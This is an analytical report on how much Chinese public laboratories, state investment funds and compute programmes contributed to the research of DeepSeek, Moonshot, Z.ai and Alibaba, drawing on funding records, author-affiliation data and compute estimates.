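Ding and Xiao studied 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. BAAI, Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab helped develop 11 of them, so public laboratories played a major role in Chinese model research before ChatGPT.

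The most famous result was WuDao 2.0, which BAAI announced in summer 2021. News reports described it as a single model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Ding and Xiao judged it overhyped. WuDao 2.0 was really a series of separate models for text, images and other material, and no paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. The language model in the series had 11 billion parameters, or 198 billion in a mixture-of-experts version.

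Models with large parameter counts often received very little training. PanGu-α, which Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University and a startup released in April 2021, had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. Its developers stopped training it after 40 billion tokens, about one token for every five parameters, and used only about 22 percent of GPT-3's training compute. DeepSeek later trained V3 on 370 times as many tokens as PanGu-α.

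Private developers had the same problem. That April, Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter model after 35 days of training instead of the planned 120. Alibaba also pursued larger models as eagerly as the public laboratories did. It announced a model with 10 trillion parameters in October 2021, and six months later it joined BAAI, Tsinghua University and Zhejiang Lab in building BaGuaLu, which had 14.5 trillion. This evidence doesn't clearly show that public laboratories were better or worse than Chinese companies at the time.

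Peng Cheng's most practical help to a company was computing power. Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan partly on its own Nvidia chips and partly on Huawei chips at the laboratory. Released in December 2021, the model was then the largest in China that used all its parameters for every token. Baidu estimated that training it took about as much computing as training GPT-3, which was released 19 months earlier.

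After ChatGPT's release, companies pulled ahead of state laboratories and universities. Every model that held the Chinese lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index between August 2025 and April 2026 came from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory built its scientific model, Intern-S1, on top of Alibaba's Qwen3. Using an open model was sensible, but it meant a leading public laboratory relied on a company for the most expensive part of the work.

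Private money probably explains much of the change. Moonshot alone raised over $1.3 billion in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026). A developer with that much can buy computing power and compete for the best researchers. It also needs a strong model to keep its investors, whereas a public laboratory can satisfy its backers with papers and announcements.

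### From WuDao to Z.ai

Tang Jie led the WuDao project as a Tsinghua professor and BAAI's vice director of academics. LabIndex's *Jie Tang (唐杰)* dates the founding of Zhipu, now Z.ai, to June 2019, as a spin-off from Tang's research group at Tsinghua. The first WuDao model came out in December 2020. Zhipu therefore didn't grow out of WuDao, and Tsinghua University is only half right in writing that Tang and his team created the company to develop WuDao's uses further. Tang was involved in the company, the university group and the state laboratory at the same time, and work passed between them.

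GLM is the clearest example of research that passed to the company. The method trains a model to fill in missing stretches of text. The paper *GLM* (2021) reports that a model about the size of Google's BERT-Large averaged 77.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of language comprehension tests, compared with 71.2 for a version of BERT that the researchers trained on the same data. In August 2022, Tsinghua, BAAI and Zhipu released GLM-130B, an open-source Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters, but Ding and Xiao found that users had to apply for access and state their background and intended use. Z.ai still uses the name GLM for its models.

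This head start gave Zhipu a working model with more than 100 billion parameters three months before ChatGPT came out, when Moonshot and DeepSeek didn't yet exist. But the original method explains little about Z.ai's current position. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, uses an attention design from Moonshot and DeepSeek.

It's also unclear how much of the early work needed a state laboratory. WuDao's first language model had 2.6 billion parameters and took two weeks to train on 64 Nvidia chips. Even at $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $43,000, which a well-funded university group could have found elsewhere. BAAI's help was more important for the larger models. It supplied the computing for WuDao 2.0's language model and released WuDaoCorpora, a collection of 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English that one professor's group would have struggled to assemble.

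Nearly 100 co-authors contributed to BAAI's 200-page review of research on large models. In April 2022, it emerged that more than ten sections contained plagiarism. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had handed the writing to graduate students, some of whom had as little as a week per section. Ding and Xiao took the scandal as a sign that BAAI might have difficulty coordinating large groups and checking their work.

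### What Moonshot and Alibaba took from public research

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, joined Tang's laboratory as a Tsinghua undergraduate. Tang called Yang the best student he had seen in years. Yang then went to Carnegie Mellon University for a doctorate and interned at Meta and Google. His best-known papers, *Transformer-XL* and *XLNet*, both published in 2019, date from his time in the United States.

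Back in China, Yang ran Recurrent AI, a startup that was one of PanGu-α's four developers. He also co-authored *GLM*, and ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* describes him as a technical contributor to both PanGu and WuDao. So he had worked on two state-backed model projects about two years before he founded Moonshot in 2023. Two of his co-founders, Zhang Yutao and Zhou Xinyu, were friends from Tsinghua.

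Yang probably gained experience and contacts from these projects. No dataset or training method is known to have passed from WuDao to Moonshot. The company's early speciality, models that could process very long texts, is closer to Yang's earlier research, since *Transformer-XL* was about helping transformers use longer texts. Yang also trained in the United States, so if a state deserves some credit for Kimi for training Moonshot's founder, the United States does too.

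Alibaba's exchange with public research went in both directions. In March 2021, Alibaba and Tsinghua released M6, a model for images and text. Junyang Lin, who later led the Qwen team, was first author of the M6 paper, and Tang was a co-author. The developers also built a dataset of 1.9 terabytes of images and 292 gigabytes of text. WuDao 2.0's language model and BaGuaLu both used this dataset, so here a company helped the state laboratory.

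The contacts continued in January 2026, when Tsinghua and Z.ai hosted a conference in Beijing where Tang, Yang and Lin all spoke, along with Tencent's Yao Shunyu, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* says the idea for the conference came from a Tsinghua laboratory for large models. Such meetings help competitors learn what the others are trying, though they already learn a great deal from one another's papers.

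### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek has no comparable link to a state laboratory, so its connection to the state must run mainly through its staff. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a catalogue that records which institutions researchers name on their publications. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers that added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

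| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Chinese institutions only | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five or more years in the United States | 9 | 13 |

In the 2025 sample, 197 of the 201 authors had been at a Chinese institution at some point. The five institutions with the most authors were all public. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation, had 53, though only 18 were at the academy itself and the rest were at its many institutes. Peking University had 21, Tsinghua had 16, and Sun Yat-sen University and Nanjing University had ten each.

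Of the 49 researchers with American experience in the first study, 31 had spent just one year in the United States. In the update, 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and a longer stay in America did not make them more likely to remain there. The 80 authors with American experience were also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. DeepSeek therefore drew on American universities for some of its most accomplished people, though most of its staff had never studied or worked there.

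These percentages are less certain than they look because a catalogue like OpenAlex must match papers to people, and many Chinese researchers have the same name when it is written in Latin letters. The 2025 study lists some DeepSeek authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. It also describes Liang Wenfeng, who studied in Hangzhou and built his hedge fund there, as having moved back and forth between China and the United States. The catalogue has probably merged the records of some DeepSeek staff with those of other people. If so, the true share with purely Chinese careers may be higher than 55 percent.

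An error in the other direction is also possible, because the catalogue has no record of anyone who took a degree abroad without publishing anything. Not all the authors are researchers. Of the 197 people listed for V3, 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labelled data, and 17 worked on business or legal compliance. Even so, these errors seem unlikely to be large enough to overturn the main finding that China trained most of DeepSeek's staff.

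Zegart and Johnston see a deliberate national strategy in the careers of the 31 people who worked on all five early papers. They suggest that China treats foreign experience as an investment, sending promising researchers abroad and bringing them back. Their data don't show this, because publication records don't include who paid for the researchers' time abroad or why they returned. The pattern would look the same if they had come back for family, salary or the chance to work at DeepSeek.

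### Broad support and direction

Many governments pay for universities, so public research and education count as state coordination only where officials direct them towards AI. BAAI clearly counts, but a computer science degree from Peking University usually doesn't.

Broad support can be hard to distinguish from direction. *GLM* acknowledges support from BAAI and a National Natural Science Foundation grant for distinguished young scholars, which rewards individual scientists. The paper doesn't specify how much support came from each.

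Scanlon (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, argues that DeepSeek was a product of state-backed innovation. Scanlon's evidence includes a national research programme with a focus on AI, which has given out $3 billion and whose second-largest beneficiary was Zhejiang University, where Liang studied. But Liang finished his master's degree there in 2010, seven years before the national AI plan. The grants could have helped to train younger people whom DeepSeek hired, but Zhejiang University is not among the five institutions with the most DeepSeek authors.

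The tests of timing and reach give different answers for each developer:

| Developer | Link to public research | Did it come before the company's main advances? | Was it directed at AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Tang led WuDao; BAAI supported GLM | Yes | Yes, in part |
| Moonshot | Founders studied at Tsinghua; Yang worked on WuDao and PanGu | Yes | The two projects were, the degrees were not |
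| Alibaba | Joint models with Tsinghua and BAAI; co-founded Zhejiang Lab | Yes | Yes, but Alibaba contributed data and money of its own |
| DeepSeek | Staff and interns from public universities | Yes | No sign of it |

These links existed before the companies' recent successes, while much of the praise and attention came afterwards, so timing is not the main problem for the claim. The bigger problem is that the direct links are strongest where the contribution to research is weakest. Z.ai has the closest ties to a state laboratory but has mostly combined other developers' methods, whereas DeepSeek has the weakest ties and introduced several of the methods that its competitors adopted. With only four companies, this pattern could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if state laboratories were driving the advances.

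WuDao is still the best evidence in favour of coordination. BAAI put public money into large language models two years before ChatGPT, when few private investors in China were interested in them. The scientists at BAAI probably chose the subject themselves. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as applications such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, and did not see the potential of generative models. If so, the state helped by giving good researchers money and a broad goal, and letting them decide the details.

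The government seems to have had even less influence on DeepSeek's direction. The Carnegie Endowment says China's leaders were apparently surprised by its success, which suggests they had not planned it. DeepSeek influenced other companies more visibly than any ministry did. Its progress in early 2025 made investors care less about user numbers and more about model quality. Moonshot cut its advertising, abandoned its K1 model and concentrated on K2, according to Caixin Global.

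The companies almost certainly could not have done without public research, because China's public universities supplied most of the highly trained people they needed. American companies also depend on graduates of public universities and on research that the US government funded. Such broad public support helps explain why China could compete at all, but it explains less well why Chinese developers caught up when they did, since the universities had been good for years before 2025.

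### Limits on researchers' travel

The Chinese state also restricts foreign travel by people it helped to train. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that leading AI researchers, executives and startup founders in the private sector, including at Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. Beijing had long restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, but extending such limits to private firms was unusual. Some private-sector engineers previously had to report their trips but did not need permission.

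The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who couldn't say how many employees the limits covered. China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. In late September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

Public rules have also become stricter. Since September 15, people who break China's rules on importing and exporting technology can be barred from leaving the country, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Those who engage in illegal activities abroad can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. The State Council said the rules were meant to "safeguard national sovereignty, security, and development interests". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told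 AFP that the wording was vague enough to give officials wide discretion.

The government's travel limits are understandable. Beijing demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion deal to buy Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. If a few researchers know how to train a frontier model, a competitor can learn a lot by hiring one of them. The limits might help China keep its methods secret, although DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of theirs anyway.

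The harm to research could be greater. Researchers who can't travel freely miss conferences and informal conversations with foreign colleagues. Bloomberg noted that the travel limits could make it harder for companies to recruit and keep staff, and could force ambitious engineers to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. This is a particular risk for a company like DeepSeek, whose most cited authors have American experience. A young researcher in California may hesitate to return for a job in Hangzhou if they would then need permission to leave.

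Nobody has measured these effects yet. The limits are too recent to have influenced DeepSeek V4, which came out a month before the first report. Most researchers who might stay abroad because of them have not had to decide. Data from the next few years on where Chinese researchers settle will show whether the share who end up in China stays near 70 percent or falls.

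## Does state investment help model developers do research?

State investment contributed little to the research that narrowed the gap, because most of it reached the developers after that research was done. It could matter more for the next models. State investors supplied about 2 percent of DeepSeek's first outside funding round in June 2026 and about 27 percent of its second round in October.

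### How state money reaches a developer

The central government invests in AI through a chain of funds. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, has financed Chinese chipmakers since 2014. In January 2025, its third phase, Big Fund III, and a Shanghai investment company set up the National AI Fund with 60.06 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion), according to Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025). The new fund has a 13-year term and is meant to "invest early, invest small", according to 钛媒体's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift* (2025). An official at its launch showed particular interest in robots.

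Cities and provinces mostly invest through guidance funds. A city puts money into several smaller funds, whose managers raise the rest from other investors and choose the companies. In January 2026 Shanghai picked 17 such funds, six of them for AI. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) puts the city's contribution at 4.71 billion yuan and the combined size of the funds at 22.89 billion, so other investors supply almost four yuan for every yuan from the city. This makes the state's share of a company hard to measure. If one of these funds bought 5 percent of a developer, the city's share would be about 1 percent.

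Guidance funds have well-known faults. Local governments use them to poach companies from their neighbours, managers avoid risk, and officials interfere in investment decisions. In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025) issued rules against these three practices. Avoiding risk is especially harmful to research, where many good ideas fail.

State-owned companies can also buy shares in a model developer with their own money. A telecom operator such as China Mobile can then become a customer of the developer or rent computing power to it.

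Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to data from the company PitchBook reported in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). State participation grew even as total investment in Chinese AI fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $10–11 billion a year since 2024. The deal counts are weak evidence about model research because they include chips and data centres, which PitchBook's analyst named among the sectors where the state can invest most readily.

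### DeepSeek's first round

The Information reported that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model led DeepSeek to seek outside money. In mid-April, DeepSeek sought $300 million at a $10 billion valuation. Three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that China's Big Fund was in talks to lead the round at a $45 billion valuation. TNW's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* concluded that DeepSeek was becoming a "state-backed national champion". Lazarus wrote that the company's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government.

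The National AI Fund contributed about 0.98 billion yuan, or 1.9 percent, of the 51 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in the round that closed in June, according to the list in *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？* (叶, 2026). Founder Liang Wenfeng put in about 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and a related fund 5 billion together. NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms IDG Capital and Monolith put in 3 billion each, and two smaller firms 1.5 billion each.

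These amounts come from press reports that the investors did not confirm, but the company register supports most of them. In July the register listed the National AI Fund as holding 0.28 percent of DeepSeek and the other outside investors' partnership as holding 8.52 percent, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). If 0.98 billion yuan bought 0.28 percent, DeepSeek was worth 350 billion yuan. At that valuation, 8.52 percent would cost 29.8 billion, close to the 30 billion those investors reportedly paid. The new shares don't account for Liang's 20 billion. Liang may have invested that money separately, perhaps in April, when a personal investment raised DeepSeek's registered capital by half.

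Under the deal's unusual terms, most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes, and they can't sell for five years unless DeepSeek goes public sooner. In return, they receive financial information and a first chance to invest in later rounds (陈, 2026, *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*). Only the National AI Fund invested directly, and it got votes and no lock-up.

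This exception looks like a way for the state to gain influence, and a state investor who was not part of the deal told 叶 that it did express the will of the state. But the investor also gave a more mundane reason, which is that a state fund can satisfy its auditors more easily if it exercises its own shareholder rights. In the October round, one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a structure, which fits this second explanation (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*).

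A 0.28 percent stake gives the National AI Fund almost no power in an ordinary shareholder vote. TNW put Liang's direct and indirect ownership at about 84 percent before the round. The new shares diluted that to about 77 percent, but if Liang also votes the partnership's 8.5 percent, he controls about 85 percent of the votes, slightly more than before. The fund could still have influence if it negotiated a veto or a board seat, but the reported terms include neither.

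### The October round

The second round began within weeks of the first, but in July DeepSeek told investors it was suspending the deal, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of remarks made to investors in the first round (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). The round resumed in August with a target of 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion before the new money, according to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*. DeepSeek then raised the target to 80 billion and later to about 100 billion yuan.

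DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors by the end of October, according to *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (毕, 2026), which cites The Information. DeepSeek set a larger target partly because of the price of Nvidia chips. In four months, the price of a server with eight B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek also wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended.

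The register also confirms the size of this round. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.45 million yuan to 19.92 million, so the new shares make up 17.4 percent of the company. That matches the share an investment of 105.5 billion should buy in a company previously worth 500 billion (105.5 / 605.5).

杨 also gives each investor's share of the new partnership. Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought 9.57 percent of it, so the partnership holds about 104.5 billion. This makes it possible to calculate what the state investors paid:

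| State investor | Share of the partnership | Investment (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities, a stockbroker | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| China Life, an insurer, through a related fund | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| CICC, an investment bank, through two vehicles | 1.91% | 2.0 |
| SMIC, a chipmaker, through a related fund | 1.60% | 1.7 |
| National AI Fund | Not listed as a partner | 1.0 |
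| Total | | 28.7 |

The total is 27 percent of the round, matching the share that The Information reported. Together with the June investment, it gives these state investors an economic interest of about 5 percent in DeepSeek. This excludes small indirect stakes, such as those that several state-owned banks hold through a green development fund, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

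The increase from 2 to 27 percent came almost entirely from state-owned companies, since the National AI Fund invested about the same amount both times. The fund's two investments total roughly 3 percent of its capital, a small share to put into China's best-known laboratory. China Mobile and the other companies invested through a partnership whose manager Liang controls, presumably without voting rights, as in June. They had little bargaining power. People close to the deal told 杨 that investors who asked for better terms generally found no room to negotiate.

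### What the money came too late to pay for

State investment in DeepSeek came too late to pay for V3, R1, V4 or any method the company published up to V4, including multi-head latent attention, GRPO and sparse attention. DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, and its first outside investment closed in June. Until April, according to TNW, the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for everything.

陈 reports that many people in the Chinese AI industry attribute R1's success partly to DeepSeek's lack of investors, which freed it from pressure to make money quickly. This is plausible, but it's only an opinion. A founder with less money or less interest in research could have used the same freedom badly.

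Moonshot relied mainly on private investors. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reported that by May 2026 its state investors included China Mobile, the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund and a fund under Shanghai's state-owned Guosheng Group. Meituan, a private company, led that month's funding round. In July, the month Moonshot launched K3, a technology fund belonging to the national social security system appeared among the company's shareholders. New state money might have helped with the last stages of K3's training, but the research behind the model was older. Moonshot had published its improvements to the Muon optimiser and its work on Kimi Linear in 2025.

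Z.ai took state money earlier than DeepSeek. Capital owned by the city of Beijing bought shares when the company went public in January 2026, and the state-backed academy BAAI had supported the original GLM research years before. So in Z.ai's case state money did come before some important models:

| Developer | Main source of money before 2026 | State investment | Before it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
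| DeepSeek | High-Flyer and Liang | June and October 2026 | V3, R1, V4 | V4.1 Flash |
| Moonshot | Private investors | By May 2026 | Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.6 | Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai | A mixture | By January 2026 | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 |

Comparing Z.ai, which has state shareholders, with DeepSeek and Moonshot doesn't support the claim that state shareholders lead to better research. If state investment strongly helped, Z.ai should have progressed fastest or contributed the most new methods. In July 2026 its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising only slightly faster than Moonshot's. Z.ai also built largely on architectures that DeepSeek and Moonshot had developed with private money. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and Z.ai might have done worse without the state.

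### Would private investors have paid anyway?

Even state money that arrives before an advance contributes to it only if the developer couldn't have raised the money elsewhere. DeepSeek clearly could have in June, since its valuation rose fivefold during the negotiations and Liang chose among the interested investors. If the National AI Fund hadn't invested its 0.98 billion yuan, another investor would almost certainly have supplied that amount.

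The state's 28.7 billion yuan in October would have been harder to replace, but 杨 says demand exceeded supply in that round too. DeepSeek rejected at least one investor whom several fund managers had wanted to bring in, and private investors contributed 76.8 billion yuan, well above the original target of 50 billion. Some potential investors, though, decided to wait after calculating their after-tax returns, so demand was limited at that price. State investors therefore made the round at most 28.7 billion yuan larger than it would have been without them. At October prices, that would buy about 1,500 Nvidia servers with 12,000 chips in total, if DeepSeek could get them.

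DeepSeek couldn't have paid such sums from its sales. It earned only 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026. By September its sales had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). At that rate, it would need about 23 years of sales to match what it raised in the two rounds. Outside capital therefore matters a great deal to its future research, though these figures don't show how much of that capital had to come from the state.

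The state might also have helped by making private investors more confident. In TNW's view, the Big Fund's reported interest had added a premium to DeepSeek's valuation. A higher valuation lets a company raise more money for the same number of shares. But DeepSeek's valuation had already doubled before the Big Fund was mentioned, and it stayed high even though the National AI Fund took only a tiny stake.

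Governments have also reduced the supply of private money. The United States has barred its investors from backing Chinese AI companies since January 2025. In late April 2026 China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without permission, according to Lazarus. Some state investment in Moonshot may therefore replace foreign money that Beijing and Washington keep out. A fair estimate of how much the state has helped would subtract what its own restrictions cost the company.

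### The case for and against state shareholding

Angela Zhang, the law professor who studied China's robotaxi permits, argues in The Wire China that it is naive to see the DeepSeek investment merely as support for a national champion. Zhang and S. Alex Yang of the London Business School compare the Chinese state to a digital platform operator that attracts companies with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another, and makes it hard for them to leave. On this view, the National AI Fund invests across the supply chain, from chip design to applications, so that the parts work together. If DeepSeek adapts its models to Chinese chips, developers around the world who use those models have more reason to buy the chips.

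Private companies follow the same strategy. Alibaba has reportedly made part of its investment in several leading laboratories as cloud credits, which tie the laboratories to its computers. Zhang's comparison explains why a fund that grew out of a chip fund would want shares in a model developer.

The order of events weakens this argument, though, because DeepSeek had already adapted V4 to Huawei's chips when the National AI Fund bought its first shares. The prospect of state investment may have encouraged the work, but export controls and demand from public customers also gave DeepSeek reasons to do it. DeepSeek also seems to have done much of the coordinating itself. 杨 reports that it looked for investors whose businesses fitted with its own, and the October list includes phone makers, car makers, chipmakers and telephone operators. This looks like the network Zhang describes, but with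 a private company choosing the members.

Zhang acknowledges that critics of state investment associate the Big Fund's earlier chip investments with widespread corruption and waste, but replies that China has since changed its strategy, so the old failures are a poor guide. The DeepSeek deals are somewhat protected against the usual kind of waste because the state invested alongside private companies that were risking their own money. But private investors can get carried away too, and a fund that pays 350 billion yuan for a company with very little revenue can lose a lot. Paying that much is also hard to reconcile with the instruction to invest early and small. The same sum might have done more for research at a young laboratory that private investors had ignored.

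The other worry is that state shareholders will redirect research. Before the first round closed, TNW warned that these shareholders might expect DeepSeek to apply stricter content controls, favour domestic customers, or publish less. So far there's little sign of this. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would put groundbreaking research ahead of quick profits and continue to release open models. V4.1 Flash, released in September, is an open-weight model, according to Sacra, a private-company research firm.

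The National AI Fund's votes are a weak tool for changing DeepSeek's direction, and the government has stronger ones. State regulators must approve DeepSeek's planned listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, which it has hired CITIC Securities, one of its new investors, to prepare. Officials can also write rules for models, decide what public customers buy, and refuse researchers permission to travel. They had these powers before the state owned any shares. Shareholding may even make officials more careful, because the government loses money if it harms a company it partly owns. Zhang warns of this effect in proposals for the American government to buy into AI companies, since a government that owns shares might hesitate to enforce safety rules.

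State-owned companies could help research by supplying things other than cash. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that China Mobile might give Moonshot steadier access to computing power and a way to reach hundreds of millions of users. The computing power would directly help research. But Wang was describing what the partnership could eventually do, and Moonshot could also rent computers from China Mobile without selling it shares.

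### What the first results could show

V4.1 Flash can't show much about the effect of state investment. DeepSeek released it about three months after the June round closed, so the company had little time to hire people and install chips. The Information also reported that DeepSeek used outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to develop a version of the model in October. Sacra calls the report unconfirmed, but if it is right, part of any improvement in that version came from distillation.

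DeepSeek plans to spend the October money on training, computing power and hiring, and it is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The register recorded the new investors only in November, so the first flagship model that depends heavily on this money will probably come out in 2027 at the earliest. If that model narrowed the gap with the US while Moonshot and Alibaba fell further behind, the extra capital would be a likely cause. But state investors supplied only 19 percent of the money in the two rounds, and nobody can trace their share to particular training runs.

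A fall in the AI market would better show whether state investment helps research. Shares in Z.ai and MiniMax have already dropped sharply, partly because early investors sold when their lock-ups ended. If private investors withdrew from Chinese AI and the National AI Fund used the rest of its 13-year term to keep good laboratories running, the state would be paying for research that would otherwise stop. It hasn't had to do that for DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have had more willing investors than they needed.

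DeepSeek's papers will give an earlier indication of whether its new shareholders are changing its research. A shift from general methods like those in V4's report to adapting models for particular state customers, or an end to open releases, would support the critics. But state investment might not be the cause, because DeepSeek is also preparing to go public, and private shareholders may want more revenue and fewer published secrets too.

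## Can state coordination supply enough computing power for research?

Chinese state programmes can't yet supply enough computing power for frontier research. They have increased the supply of Chinese chips, data centres and cheap computing rentals, which mostly helps companies run finished models. To train new models, the leading developers still want Nvidia chips and often rent them abroad. A US rule of November 19, 2026 has made renting them abroad much harder.

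### Why research takes more than the final training run

The training run that produced DeepSeek V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, but a lab also needs a lot of computing for work that never appears in a released model. To test whether a new kind of attention is better, researchers train two small models that differ only in that respect. They then repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because some improvements disappear as models grow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and that other labs show the same pattern.

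Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power because the model has to generate every attempt in full. When DeepSeek trained its small mathematics model with GRPO, it used 144,000 questions with 64 attempts each, or about 9.2 million answers. Synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for later training, takes a lot of computing power for the same reason. By the 6 × N × D rule, where N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens, training on a token takes about 6 × N operations, while generating one takes about 2 × N. If a developer generates ten versions of a text and keeps the best, each token it keeps has taken about 20 × N operations before any training on it.

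In ChinaTalk's two-part study *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimates that all Chinese developers together use about 298 million chip-hours a year for training, including failed runs and experiments. That is 107 times V3's run. He assumes that training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent of capacity, or about 2,336 hours per chip, so China would need about 128,000 H100-class chips for training. He started from V3's published figure, so the estimate may be too low for 2026, when models are larger.

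### How much computing power do the two countries have?

Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The unit ignores memory, connections and software, so it flatters chips that are fast on paper but hard to use. These estimates are for about the end of 2025:

| Developer or source | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Estimate by |
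|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Epoch AI |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Epoch AI |
| All of China | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 | ChinaTalk |
| China: foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| China: smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | ChinaTalk |
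| China: Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | ChinaTalk |
| China: chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | ChinaTalk |

OpenAI alone had about 60 percent as much computing power as all of China, whose total also has to cover video apps, surveillance and every other use of AI. OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and customers in 2025. The research half, some 870,000 H100-equivalents, was nearly seven times Corvino's estimate for all AI training in China.

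ChinaTalk estimated China's computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents in two ways, by counting chips and by adding up the computing power Chinese companies need for their uses of AI. The agreement between the two gives the estimate only limited support, because the second method relies on a guess. It found a need for 558,000 H100-equivalents and divided this by 20 percent, the assumed share of chips in use at any moment. Assuming 10 percent would have given 5.6 million, and 30 percent would have given 1.9 million.

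Epoch AI's figures are of the same order of magnitude. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's computing power at just over 5 percent and falling, or about a million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips add 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

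A single final training run needs only a small part of this. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained it on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, pre-training took between 0.9 and 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3. Ten thousand H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would finish that in about one to two and a half months. Estimates for the newest American models would be guesswork because their developers don't publish the necessary numbers. OpenAI's research capacity at the end of 2025 could have run K3's pre-training 100 to 300 times in three months.

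China as a whole has plenty of computing power for a model like K3. The difficulty is getting tens of thousands of good chips into one place, under one capable lab's control, with enough left over for experiments.

### From state funds to finished chips

The state pays for chipmaking through the Big Fund and local funds, and the effort is much older than the AI boom. Chan dates China's two largest contract chipmakers, Hua Hong and SMIC, to the 1990s and 2000. American restrictions later made self-sufficiency urgent, first by cutting Huawei off from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and then by limiting sales of AI chips and the machines that make them. Chan credits Huawei with the lead role in coordinating Chinese chipmakers and equipment suppliers, so a company does much of the organising even in this state-funded industry.

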